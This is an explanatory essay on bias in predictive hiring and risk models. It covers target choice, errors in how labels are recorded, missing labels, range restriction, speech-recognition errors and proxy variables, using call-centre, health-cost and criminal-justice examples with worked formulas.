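| Length of stay | How well the person does the job | Outside offers, commuting, family duties, treatment at work |

Employers already have plenty of data on past hiring decisions, but it records what recruiters thought of applicants, not how anyone performed. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky warn in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) that a model of who is likely to be hired can reproduce an organisation's old prejudices. Their example is Amazon's résumé model, which the company abandoned and which systematically favoured men. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that Amazon had trained it on résumés from the previous ten years, most of which came from men. Amazon hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the bias came from recruiters'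 decisions and how much from the shortage of women in the data.

A model of resemblance learns what distinguishes a company's employees from other people. The testing company pymetrics used this approach with online games. If everyone at the call centre lives nearby and went to the same two schools, an applicant from one of those schools will score well. The target can't show whether the school matters, because it doesn't compare good employees with bad ones. Training only on the best employees helps a little, but someone has to pick them, usually from ratings or sales, and the faults of that measure carry over to the model. The problem can also grow over time, as the people the model selects join the staff and the company retrains it on a more uniform workforce. Jacobs describes such feedback as a general feature of measurement, since the way people define a measure changes the thing they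 are measuring.

Supervisor ratings are the only target of the five that could in principle cover the whole job. A supervisor can consider a patient explanation or a well-handled complaint, neither of which appears in a sales figure. But the rating depends entirely on one person's judgement, and mistakes in recording that judgement add further error.

Sales figures look more objective, and for some jobs they are close to what the employer wants. Their contamination is often fixable. For example, a call centre can remove most of the advantage of getting easy customers by routing calls to staff at random within each shift. Deficiency is harder to fix. If the best seller misleads callers, adjusting the sales figures won't reveal it, and the company has to record something else, such as cancellations.

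How well length of stay works as a target depends heavily on what the employer wants. If training is expensive and people often leave within weeks, staying is part of what the employer wants, and length of stay is hardly a proxy at all. It is a poor proxy for skill, because good employees get better offers elsewhere and weak ones may stay for lack of them.

A company can also combine several targets, as the health algorithm's manufacturer did. This reduces deficiency, since one measure covers what another omits, but some contamination from every part carries over into the combination. One data scientist in *Measurement as Bricolage* tried to measure students' "academic work ethic" by taking the difference between their actual grades and the grades their test scores would predict. The results agreed with later graduation rates, and the students marked as lacking work ethic were more willing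 to copy homework. But a student who is ill or works nights will also get lower grades than test scores predict. Combined targets are also harder to explain. Another participant gave up on a multi-part measure of student engagement because colleagues distrusted it whenever its results contradicted their views.

### Comparing candidates before training

Gottfredson (1991) notes in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* that there is generally no ultimate criterion against which to check other measures. Psychologists call this the criterion problem. Employers can still compare possible targets with each other, and they can do most of this without a model.

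Choosing a target begins with a description of good performance, which people who know the job should write before they look at the available data. Jacobs separates the question of whether people agree on what the quality is from the question of whether the proposed measure matches it. If the call centre's managers disagree about whether a good agent is quick or thorough, choosing a target will not settle that. Once they agree, they can list what each candidate target misses and what it adds. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* reduces the matter to whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. That is the right question, but a developer who has already picked a target can easily answer yes.

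An analyst with data on several candidate targets can make a stronger check. Bills and diagnoses were enough to show that Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, so an analyst could have found this before anyone trained an algorithm. The call centre could likewise check whether ratings differ by group among employees with similar complaint and cancellation records. A difference wouldn't show which measure was at fault, but it would show that the choice between them affects the groups differently.

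Collecting a better measure for a small sample is often worth the expense. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a national health survey that records whether a doctor has ever diagnosed each person with diabetes. The survey also gives everyone a blood test, which can catch cases that doctors have missed. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk in every group, as measured by diagnoses and blood tests together. The error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, probably in part because they have less access to doctors. Omitting race did not cause the error, because the model included it as an input.

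For the call centre, the equivalent of the blood test might be grades given by several trained assessors to the calls of a few hundred employees. The company could then measure how closely ratings, sales and length of stay each follow the grades, overall and within each group. It could also compare a trained model's scores with the grades directly, instead of inferring the correlation from a and b. The grades would have faults too, and a few hundred people may be too few to reveal a modest difference between groups.

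A participant in *Measurement as Bricolage* worked on an online learning platform for which only a few schools supplied reading-test scores. The team used pupils' work in an early lesson as a substitute and checked it against the scores they had. The participant accepted a rough match because little depended on the result, but said that a use such as university admissions might call for a stricter standard. Hiring might call for one for the same reason.

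Finally, a company can train a small trial model on each of the remaining candidate targets and compare whom the models would select. In the health-cost study, the three trial models found similar shares of avoidable costs but selected very different shares of Black patients. When the selections differ this much, the people responsible for the programme should choose the target rather than leave the choice to the data scientist.

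Software gives developers little help in choosing a target. *Measurement as Bricolage* identifies only two earlier systems designed specifically for this purpose. Developers use most fairness-checking tools after they have chosen the target.

### Imperfect targets and human judgement

Every target is imperfect, but because recruiters and doctors are too, a company might reasonably argue that a model with a flawed target still chooses better than people do without a model. In a related response to the health-cost study, a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News called the researchers' conclusions misleading because the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide enrolment, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

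The study contains some evidence on both points. The patients who actually enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of its active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing the same number of people:

| Way of choosing | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 3.4% | 18.3% |
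| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Selecting patients by predicted cost, the flawed target, would have found more illness than the actual process did, which supports the company's reply. It would also have enrolled slightly fewer Black patients. The doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias, since actual enrolment looked much like a random draw among patients with similar scores. The comparison doesn't isolate human judgement, because the doctors had seen the algorithm's output and enrolment also depended on administrative rules. But it doesn't support the idea that a doctor's involvement makes the target unimportant.

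The argument that a model can improve on human decisions is weakest when the target is itself a human judgement. A model trained on past hiring decisions may be more consistent than any one recruiter, but it keeps the prejudices that most recruiters share. The company also cannot show an improvement by checking the model against those same decisions, because any disagreement with the recruiters would count as the model's error.

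To show that its model beats its recruiters, the company needs an outcome that neither produced, such as graded calls from new employees. It needs to compare the model and the recruiters on that outcome within each group as well as overall. It should also compare final decisions, not just scores, because people follow algorithmic advice unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite criminal justice research in which uneven use of such advice widened the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants. They also cite a study in which store managers did better than an automatic ordering system by using information it lacked.

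Even where the reply holds, it justifies using the model only if the alternative is unaided judgement. Often, another alternative is to train a model to predict a better target. In the health-cost study, selecting patients by predicted health found more than twice as much illness as actual enrolment did, and over 50% more than selecting them by predicted cost. The hospital already had the data needed to do this.

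## How labels are recorded, and for whom

A company that has chosen a sensible target still has to record it for each person. Suppose from here on that the call centre has chosen well, and that a fair supervisor's rating would follow skill closely. The ratings it uses as labels can still be wrong for some employees, because supervisors watch some people more closely than others, and they are missing for applicants the company turned away.

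### Five sources of bias in labels

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use a causal diagram to identify five sources of bias in labels. One arrow runs from the quality people care about to the label that stands in for it. Other arrows run from the information people had to the decisions they made, and from those decisions to both the quality and the label. Guerdan and colleagues mention managers' reviews as a common proxy in hiring, and the call-centre examples below build on that.

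| Source | What goes wrong | Call-centre example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the quality it stands for | Supervisors underrate good employees who have foreign accents |
| Intervention effects | An earlier decision changed the outcome | Managers coached recruits who seemed weak, so nobody knows how they would have done without help |
| Selective labels | Only some decisions produce a label | Rejected applicants never get a rating |
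| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people | Recruiters hired few second-language speakers, so the model has few examples to learn from |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | Recruiters hired people who were warm in conversation, and callers like warmth too, but no file records it |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four sources matter only when a decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone sees it, as a hiring decision does. Guerdan and colleagues also use "outcome measurement error" for a poor choice of target, such as using cost in place of medical need. This section covers only errors in how labels are recorded.

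Sources of measurement error can interact. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) re-examined the health-cost algorithm to measure how often high cost falsely indicated high need. Among patients without high need, 37% of those outside the care programme had high costs, compared with 64% of those enrolled, probably because closer supervision leads to more treatment. Enrolling someone therefore changed how accurate that person's label was. Similarly, a coached employee's mistakes may be more likely to be recorded, because a manager is listening.

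Guerdan and colleagues found that in 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help, researchers treated the label as the truth and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes.

### When recording errors differ between groups

Suppose half of the native speakers and half of the second-language speakers at the call centre perform well. Supervisors record good performers as good 90% of the time if they are native speakers, but only 70% of the time if they are second-language speakers. They record poor performers as good 10% of the time in both groups.

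Supervisors will record 50 out of 100 native speakers as good performers, 45 correctly and 5 wrongly. They will record 40 out of 100 second-language speakers as good, 35 correctly and 5 wrongly. A model that predicted every label correctly would therefore predict rates of 50% and 40%, although the groups perform equally well. The native speakers' rate is right only because supervisors mistake as many good performers for poor ones as poor performers for good ones, 5 in each case.

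If the company knew how often supervisors made each mistake, it could undo the damage. Let p be the true share of good performers and q the recorded share. Let α be the share of poor performers recorded as good, and β the share of good performers recorded as poor. Then

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p), and so p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β).

For second-language speakers this gives (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 0.50, the true rate. For native speakers it gives 0.40 / 0.80, which is also 0.50.

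The formula also works for individual scores, provided the error rates are the same for everyone in a group. If a native speaker and a second-language speaker each have a 90% chance of performing well, a model that predicts the labels accurately gives the native speaker a score of 82% and the second-language speaker 64%. Only the native speaker would pass a cut-off of 70%, although both applicants are equally likely to perform well.

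α and β are hard to find. To learn that supervisors overlook 30% of good second-language speakers, the company needs to know who the good ones are, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need the ratings. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that observational data alone can't separate biased labels from real differences between groups. In the call centre, second-language speakers would also have a recorded rate of 40% if supervisors were equally accurate about both groups and only 37.5% of second-language speakers performed well. A manager who believed this and corrected both groups with the native speakers' error rates would widen the gap from 10 points to 12.5.

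Outside knowledge can determine the two unknown error rates in the labels. Guerdan and colleagues show that two suitable facts are enough, such as the true overall share of good performers and a type of employee who is certain to perform well. But correcting a model with estimated error rates works less well than using the true ones. In simulations with 60,000 cases, a model corrected with the true rates was right 73–75% of the time, compared with 65–69% for one corrected with estimated rates. When the two kinds of error were equally common, a model with no correction was right 75% of the time, more often than the one that used estimates.

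### People who never get a label

The call centre has ratings only for the people it hired. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé screening, had the same problem one stage earlier. Its data included demographics for all applicants, but offer outcomes only for those the firm had interviewed. If an algorithm picked someone the firm had not interviewed, the data did not show whether that was a good choice.

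*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that prejudiced hiring can bias a model in favor of the group it disadvantaged. A manager who is biased against African American applicants demands more of them, so fewer are hired, but those who are hired are stronger. A model trained on their productivity then predicts better results for African American applicants than it would have under a fairer manager.

Suppose native and second-language speakers apply for a job with identical résumés, and skill in each group averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The interview reveals each applicant's skill exactly, but nobody records it. The manager hires the best half of the native speakers and the best tenth of the second-language speakers, whose skill averages about 58 and 68 respectively. A model trained on these hires that uses only résumé and group will therefore rate second-language applicants about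 10 points higher, although the two groups of applicants are equally skilled on average.

This reversal depends on the manager choosing well within each group and on the later labels being fair. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a firm that deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants to give the group a bad record. A model trained on that record would underrate everyone in the group. If the manager in the example chose well but supervisors then took 10 points off the second-language speakers' ratings, the two biases would cancel out. Determining the direction of the bias therefore requires evidence of how the company hired, not just evidence that it was prejudiced.

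One remedy is to use some expert decisions as labels. *Ground(less) Truth* summarises the method of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021): the analyst uses the experts' decision as the label where experts would consistently make the same one, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. In simulations with missing labels, this method did better than the alternatives except when its own assumption failed. That exception is serious for hiring, because recruiters who share a prejudice also make consistent decisions.

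A company can also create the missing labels by hiring a few applicants it would normally reject, ideally chosen at random. This is risky for jobs where a bad hire does harm, but interviewing a random few carries little risk. Where experiments are impossible, analysts have to rely on data from past decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods for this case, which Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and tried on criminal justice data.

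### Why correlations shrink among the people hired

Missing labels also distort the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose scores correlate at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the company hires the top half by score. Everyone left in the data has a fairly high score, so differences in score explain less of the differences in performance, and the correlation falls to about 0.33. If the company hires only the top tenth, it falls to about 0.23. Psychologists call this range restriction.

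The standard correction, known as Thorndike's Case 2, needs the correlation r among the people hired and the ratio u of the scores' standard deviation among all applicants to that among the people hired:

corrected correlation = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

When the company hires the top half, u is about 1.66, and the formula corrects 0.33 back to 0.5. The formula assumes that performance rises with score along a straight line, that performance varies equally around that line at every score, and that the company selected on this score alone. The last assumption often fails, for example when recruiters also weigh their impressions from a conversation. The formula can then give the wrong answer, and the company can't detect the error from data on the people it hired, however much it collects.

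Range restriction can also look like measurement bias. If the company hired the top half of native speakers but only the top tenth of second-language speakers, the scores would correlate with performance at 0.33 among the native speakers hired and 0.23 among the second-language speakers hired. The model would appear to work worse for second-language speakers, even though it works equally well for both groups of applicants.

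### What supervisors' ratings show

Most research on race in performance ratings comes from the United States. Kraiger and Ford's 1985 meta-analysis pooled 74 samples of white raters and 14 of Black raters, and found that raters of each race tended to give higher ratings to employees of their own race. The correlation between an employee's race and the rating was about 0.18 in favour of white employees when the rater was white, and 0.22 in favour of Black employees when the rater was Black. These figures don't establish bias on their own, because the two groups of raters mostly assessed different people, who may have differed in performance.

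In 2005, Stauffer and Buckley reanalysed the ratings of workers whom both a Black and a white supervisor had assessed. The supervisors rated white workers similarly, but white supervisors rated Black workers lower than Black supervisors did. A difference in performance can't explain the disagreement, because both supervisors were judging the same person. White supervisors may have been too harsh, Black supervisors may have been too generous, or the two may have seen different parts of the work. Any of these is a problem for a company that trains a model on such ratings, because an employee's label then depends on who assigned it.

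Supervisors also disagree for reasons unrelated to groups. Personnel psychologists often cite a reliability of 0.52 for one supervisor's rating of overall performance, from a 1996 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) combined 224 samples. Salgado and Moscoso expected ratings collected for research to be more reliable, and they found that agreement did depend on why the employer collected the ratings. An employer who trains a model on old appraisals, which may have decided people's pay, shouldn't assume that they are as reliable as ratings from a validation study.

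### Re-arrest as a record of re-offending

Criminal risk scoring offers better evidence on recording errors than hiring does, because researchers can compare police records with surveys of offenders and victims. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the models predict who will be arrested again. The difference between offending and arrest is clearest for drug crimes. According to surveys cited in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020), white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

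Part of that gap reflects where people buy drugs. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) found that the number of days people used marijuana didn't explain the difference in arrests. The difference shrank when the researchers counted days on which people bought marijuana in public, which Black respondents reported more often. Police seemed to respond more to whether drug activity was visible than to whether it was illegal. Labels can therefore be biased even if every officer treats people in the same situation alike.

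For violent crime the gap is reversed. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states. Police made an arrest in 56% of those with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black one. Geography explains most of this difference. In Memphis, 89% of simple-assault offenders were Black and 26% of assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of offenders were Black and 54% of assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A model for Memphis alone would therefore inherit little racial bias from these labels, but a model for all of Tennessee would underestimate how dangerous people in Memphis are.

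Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much such errors affect actual risk scores. They scored 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, on four risk tools now in use. Among people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people on a 100-point scale.

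The researchers then estimated how many offences the records had missed. They took each group's arrest rates from national surveys and divided the number of arrests by the rate, so 10 arrests at a rate of 5% would mean 200 offences. They distributed the missing offences at random within each group, with more going to people who already had arrests for that crime. When they compared people with similar totals of recorded and simulated offences, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. The tools scored people on their arrest records, which tended to differ between Black and white people who had committed the same offences.

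The size of the gap is uncertain because the arrest rates are national and nobody knows who committed the missing offences. The gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, although the results for Hispanic people were not stable. The contrast between the two comparisons matters more than either number. Matching people on arrests, which amounts to checking scores against labels, made the tools look nearly fair.

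Smaller labelling errors can also change an audit's findings. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova examined what would follow if some white defendants had re-offended without being caught. They used data on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Some people attribute that difference to Black defendants' higher recorded rate of re-offending. If a further 12% of white defendants had re-offended without being caught, the two groups' true rates would be equal. But under most assumptions about who those defendants were, the tool's error rates would differ between the groups even more than they appear to.

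Biased labels also undermine the advice to give a model all available information. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding a person's neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of behaviour, because the neighbourhood partly indicates where the police are.

### More raters, trained raters and independent measures

Averaging several ratings reduces random error. If one supervisor's rating has a reliability of 0.52, the average of two has a reliability of 0.68 and the average of four 0.81, provided their errors are unrelated. Combining ratings reduces bias much less. In the call-centre example, suppose three supervisors judge each employee and the majority decides. Even if their mistakes are independent, the recorded rates are 50% and 41%, hardly better than the 50% and 40% from a single supervisor.

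Frame-of-reference training can bring raters closer to a common standard. Raters learn what good and poor work looks like, practise on examples and compare their ratings with those of experts. A 2012 meta-analysis by Roch and colleagues found that this training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation. Accuracy here means agreement with the experts, so training helps second-language speakers only if the experts judge them fairly. If the experts treat an accent as poor communication, training will make raters penalise it more consistently.

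An independent measure of the trait, like the blood tests for diabetes, is a stronger remedy, but few jobs have one. Recording how the labels were made is an easier first step. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends documenting who decided on the labels, how they were produced, and where individual discretion or a proxy makes bias likely. The call centre could store each supervisor's name with the rating, which would at least let it check whether some supervisors rate second-language speakers lower than others do.

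### Statistical correction from several imperfect labels

An analyst can learn more from three imperfect ratings than from their majority vote alone. Three yes-or-no labels produce eight possible patterns, and the shares of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of good performers and two error rates for each supervisor. The analyst can solve for all seven if the ratings are better than guesses and the supervisors' errors are unrelated among employees with the same true performance. This method is called latent class analysis. Applied separately to second-language speakers, it would recover the true rate of 50%, even though every supervisor underrates the group.

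Two yes-or-no labels per person give only three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the true rate and each label's false-positive and false-negative rates. The Hui–Walter method, from medical testing, makes these possible to estimate by combining two populations with different true rates and assuming that each test has the same error rates in both. A company worried that supervisors treat two groups differently can't use the method to compare those groups, because it assumes that the error rates don't differ.

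Latent class analysis fails when raters make the same mistakes about the same people. Suppose all three supervisors overlook the 30% of well-performing second-language speakers who have the strongest accents, and make no other errors. Because the supervisors agree perfectly, the method estimates that they are always right and that 35% of second-language speakers perform well.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, relax the assumption by allowing raters to share a source of error, as long as the data include it. The method could allow for the strength of each employee's accent, for example, but only if the company had measured it. With more than three labels, analysts can partly test whether the assumption holds. Egami and Shin developed the method mainly for labels from language models. It corrects statistics such as a difference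 between groups, but not each employee's label, so it is more useful for auditing the ratings than for training a model on them.

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses other measurements that the recording bias doesn't affect. Its example is damage from natural disasters, which some counties report better than others but sensors also record. The method estimates the underlying quantity from the independent measurements alone, then attributes systematic differences between that estimate and the official record to bias. The call centre might use the share of customers who ring back with the same problem, since supervisors' opinions don't affect it. But if some customers ring back because they dislike the agent's accent, this measure has the same bias it was meant to detect.

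Other methods use a small sample with trustworthy labels. Egami and Shin note that these methods need no assumptions about the errors in the less reliable labels, as long as the researcher controls who enters the sample, for example by drawing it at random. If trained assessors graded the calls of a few hundred randomly chosen employees, the call centre could use the differences between grades and ratings to correct the averages for all employees, though any prejudice in the grades would remain in the corrected averages.

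Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe *proxymate*, a system for checking proxies at Meta. They advise testing whether such a sample represents the population before using it, and whether the cheap labels need correcting. They prove that one popular correction makes estimates less accurate when the labels were already adequate. In two of the six uses they describe, the checks led teams to reject every candidate proxy rather than try to correct one.

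## How input data and proxy variables distort scores

Even if the call centre repairs its ratings so that they reflect skill equally well for everyone, its model can still give equally skilled applicants different scores. This is because the model's inputs are numbers that software computes from a recording, and those numbers may reflect skill better in one group than in another.

### The lens model

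The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model in the 1950s to explain how people judge things they can't observe directly. In this model, a trait affects cues in a person's behaviour, such as word choice and tone of voice, and an observer infers the trait from those cues. The inference can go wrong because a cue has little to do with the trait or because the observer gives it the wrong weight. For example, an interviewer might take fast speech as a sign of intelligence.

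Researchers often treat a machine-learning model as the observer in the lens model. Tay and colleagues extend the lens model to cover what this comparison leaves out. A setting such as a recorded interview brings out only part of a trait, and software has to turn behaviour into numbers before the model can use it. Unlike an interviewer, who tries to recognise the trait, the model is trained only to match the labels.

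Equally skilled groups can therefore differ in how the interview brings out their skill, how they behave, the inputs computed for them, or the weights applied to those inputs.

### From skill to behaviour

Answering interview questions on a webcam under a time limit is quite different from calming an angry caller. If younger applicants have had more practice talking to a camera, they may show more of their skill in the interview than equally skilled older applicants. Tay and colleagues give a similar example from LinkedIn. Younger people may not yet have a settled identity at work, so their profiles may reveal less about their personality than older people's profiles.

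To check for this, the call centre could ask trained observers to rate the skill applicants show in the interview, then compare those ratings between groups with equal ratings at work. Tay and colleagues suggest that developers who find a difference could train the model on the observers' ratings instead, so that the labels match the recordings more closely. That makes sense if the aim is to measure how people come across in interviews, but the call centre would be replacing a good measure of skill at work with a measure of interview skill.

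People with the same skill may also behave differently in the same interview. Reviews of interview research find that women smile and nod more than men. Suppose that better agents smile more within each gender, and the model adds 0.1 points for each smile per minute. If women smile two more times per minute than equally skilled men, they score 0.2 points higher.

A cue can also mean different things in different groups. Tay and colleagues mention that polite behaviour on social media may relate differently to honesty and humility among Chinese users than among American users, because the two groups express politeness differently. A model with one weight for politeness can't be right for both groups, and the weight will tend to suit whichever group supplied more of the training data.

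People have to count the behaviours themselves to find such differences, because the software's counts may contain errors. This limits the check to a few behaviours, such as smiles and pauses.

### From behaviour to computed inputs

Software that measures behaviour can work less well for some people than for others who behave identically. For example, a slow internet connection makes video stutter and facial measurements less reliable. Programs that detect smiles are themselves trained models with their own biases. Simple word lists can be biased too. One widely used list bases its scores for the emotional tone of English words on ratings by students on an introductory psychology course at a single university.

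Speech recognition is the best-documented case. Researchers usually report its word error rate, the number of words the software changes, drops or inserts, divided by the number spoken. The review *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) finds consistently higher error rates for speakers of African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five recognisers on conversations in this variety and found error rates from 28.5% to 56.4%. The two weakest have error rates of only 16–23% on their own benchmark. All five systems are small or fairly old, and conversation is hard to transcribe for any speaker, so these figures show how poor a transcript can get but don't measure the gap between groups.

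These errors matter for hiring because some companies already use AI to transcribe and analyse interview answers, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). A model that scores a transcript can't distinguish a word the applicant never said from a word the software missed. Suppose the model adds 0.05 points for each helpful phrase, such as "let me check that for you". Two applicants each use 20 such phrases, but the software transcribes 19 of the first applicant's correctly and only 14 of the second's. The second applicant scores 0.25 points lower despite using the same number of helpful phrases. If the model also uses a program's rating of the transcript's emotional tone, the missing and garbled words can distort that input too.

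*It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in an assessment of tutors. In human transcripts, Black tutors' teaching talk was of higher quality, but the difference disappeared in automatic transcripts. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) studied job interviews and found clear bias in commercial speech recognisers, but no meaningful bias in the resulting scores. Both findings are plausible because a transcription error affects a score only if it changes an input the model gives weight to. When a model uses thousands of word counts, many errors may have little effect or cancel out.

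Newer speech recognisers won't necessarily close the gap between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents, and they dispute the assumption that later, larger models will correct the disparities. Roll and Graham, in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared ten recognisers on more than 300 varieties of English. As models grew and handled native speech better, second-language speakers fell further behind in relative terms. The absolute gap can still narrow when this happens. If the error rate falls from 10% to 4% for native speakers and from 20% to 12% for second-language speakers, the ratio rises from two to three, but the difference falls from 10 points to 8. The difference is probably the better guide to the effect on interview scores, which depend on how many words the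 recogniser misses.

### How a model learns group membership

A model can use group membership as evidence of skill when the groups differ in the training sample, even if each input is accurate enough on its own. Tay and colleagues imagine a sample in which the men are more conscientious than the women. A model trained on it may use signs of gender to predict conscientiousness, and keep giving men higher scores in a population where men and women are equally conscientious.

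The size of the effect depends on how informative the other inputs are. Suppose that among the call centre's staff, skill averages 60 for native speakers and 50 for second-language speakers, with bell-curve distributions of equal width. The recordings yield an indicator x, which equals skill plus random error. Let r be the share of the variation in x within each group that reflects skill, and m the average skill of a person's group. If the model can tell the groups apart, its most accurate prediction is

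predicted skill = rx + (1 − r)m.

With r at 0.5, a native speaker with a skill of 55 scores 57.5 on average, while a second-language speaker with the same skill scores 52.5. This five-point gap is (1 − r) times the difference between the group averages, so it would be only one point if r were 0.9. The model relies more on group membership when the recordings are a less reliable measure of skill.

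The groups can also differ in how much a trait varies. Tay and colleagues point out that if conscientiousness varies more among the men in the sample, the model may rely on cues that work for men and predict less accurately for women.

Removing the group variable from the data doesn't prevent these distortions if other inputs reveal group membership. Booth and colleagues left gender out of their interview model, but they note that pitch and other voice measures still carry information about it, and the model's scores showed wider gaps between women and men than the labels did. Even when no single input reveals much, many weak clues together can reliably identify a group.

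Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure how well inputs reveal a person's group by training a second model to predict it without the group variable. The AUC for gender was 0.93 in data on US adults' incomes and above 0.99 in a set of chest X-rays. A company can run the same check on its interview data. A high AUC shows that a model could use group membership, but not that it does.

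### When another input makes scores worse

Developers often add every input they have, expecting training to ignore the useless ones. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove that this can backfire when the labels are biased. Let T be the trait, Y the label, X the inputs a model already uses, and Z a new one. Let S₁ be the best prediction of Y from X alone, and S₂ the best prediction from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the average squared error, judged against the trait, by

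E[(S₂ − T)²] − E[(S₁ − T)²] = E[Var(S₂ | X)] − 2E[Cov(S₂, T | X)].

A positive result means the new input made the scores worse. The variance term measures how much Z moves the scores of people whose other inputs are the same, and it is never negative. The covariance term is positive when those movements tend to be in the same direction as differences in the trait. If they tend to be in the opposite direction, both terms add to the error.

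The rule is simpler when Z is a single input that enters the prediction as a weighted term. A developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it correlates with the label but either does not correlate with the trait or correlates with it in the opposite direction.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain why this happens by comparing two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Heavy policing means a larger share of offences lead to arrest, so if the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other. Heavy policing also makes that person more likely to be arrested again, so adding neighbourhood to the model raises the score of the person who is less likely to offend.

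The call centre would face the same problem if its supervisors still took half a point off for a foreign accent. Suppose skill averages 3.5 in both groups, half the variation in ratings within each group is noise, and the model predicts next year's rating from this year's. Two employees are rated 3.5 this year, and one has an accent. The employee with the accent earned that rating despite the deduction, and so has an expected skill of 3.75, compared with 3.5 for the other. But supervisors will deduct half a point again next year, so the employee with the accent has an expected rating of 3.25, and the other 3.5. A model that uses accent as an input therefore gives the lower score to the employee with the higher expected skill, while a model without that input gives both the same score.

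The formula implies that a single weighted input can do harm even when the opposite-signs rule doesn't apply. This happens if, among people with the same X, its covariance with the trait has the same sign as its covariance with the label but is less than half as large. In Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' illustrative simulation, adding neighbourhood does harm until its correlation with behaviour reaches about 0.38, but the opposite-signs rule applies only up to about 0.09. Adding neighbourhood improved the prediction of arrests at every level of correlation, so a test against the labels would always have favoured the larger model.

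The usual advice holds when errors in the labels are unrelated to the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra inputs then can't make the best predictions worse. It therefore matters whether an input helps to predict the errors in the labels, as an accent does when supervisors penalise it.

A company can calculate how an input relates to the label, but not how it relates to the trait. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed why this matters by taking 25,918 felony cases from a US county and simulating which of the people arrested would go on to offend. The model that excluded neighbourhood did better if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, while the model that included it did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Real arrest data can't show which of these is true.

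Health records offer a better test because they include a measure of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' health-cost data to train two models to predict the following year's costs. One used 150 inputs covering current health, past costs, and demographics, including race. The other used only the 128 inputs on current health. They then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic conditions the following year. Regardless of how many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

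The improvement came without any change to the flawed target. Because its only inputs were health data, the model had to predict costs from illness. But the comparison removes past costs and demographics together, so it doesn't show which of them distorted the scores. It also doesn't reproduce the commercial algorithm, which didn't use race. Dropping inputs is a poor substitute for choosing a better target, but it may be the only option for an organisation that has nothing except cost data.

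### Biased labels and strong proxies together

Ceccon and colleagues tested how label bias and proxy variables combine. They used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, and studied one of the tabular datasets twice, once for gender and once for marital status. In the training data, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and they trained each model ten times. They left the test data unchanged so that a model couldn't score well by matching the altered labels.

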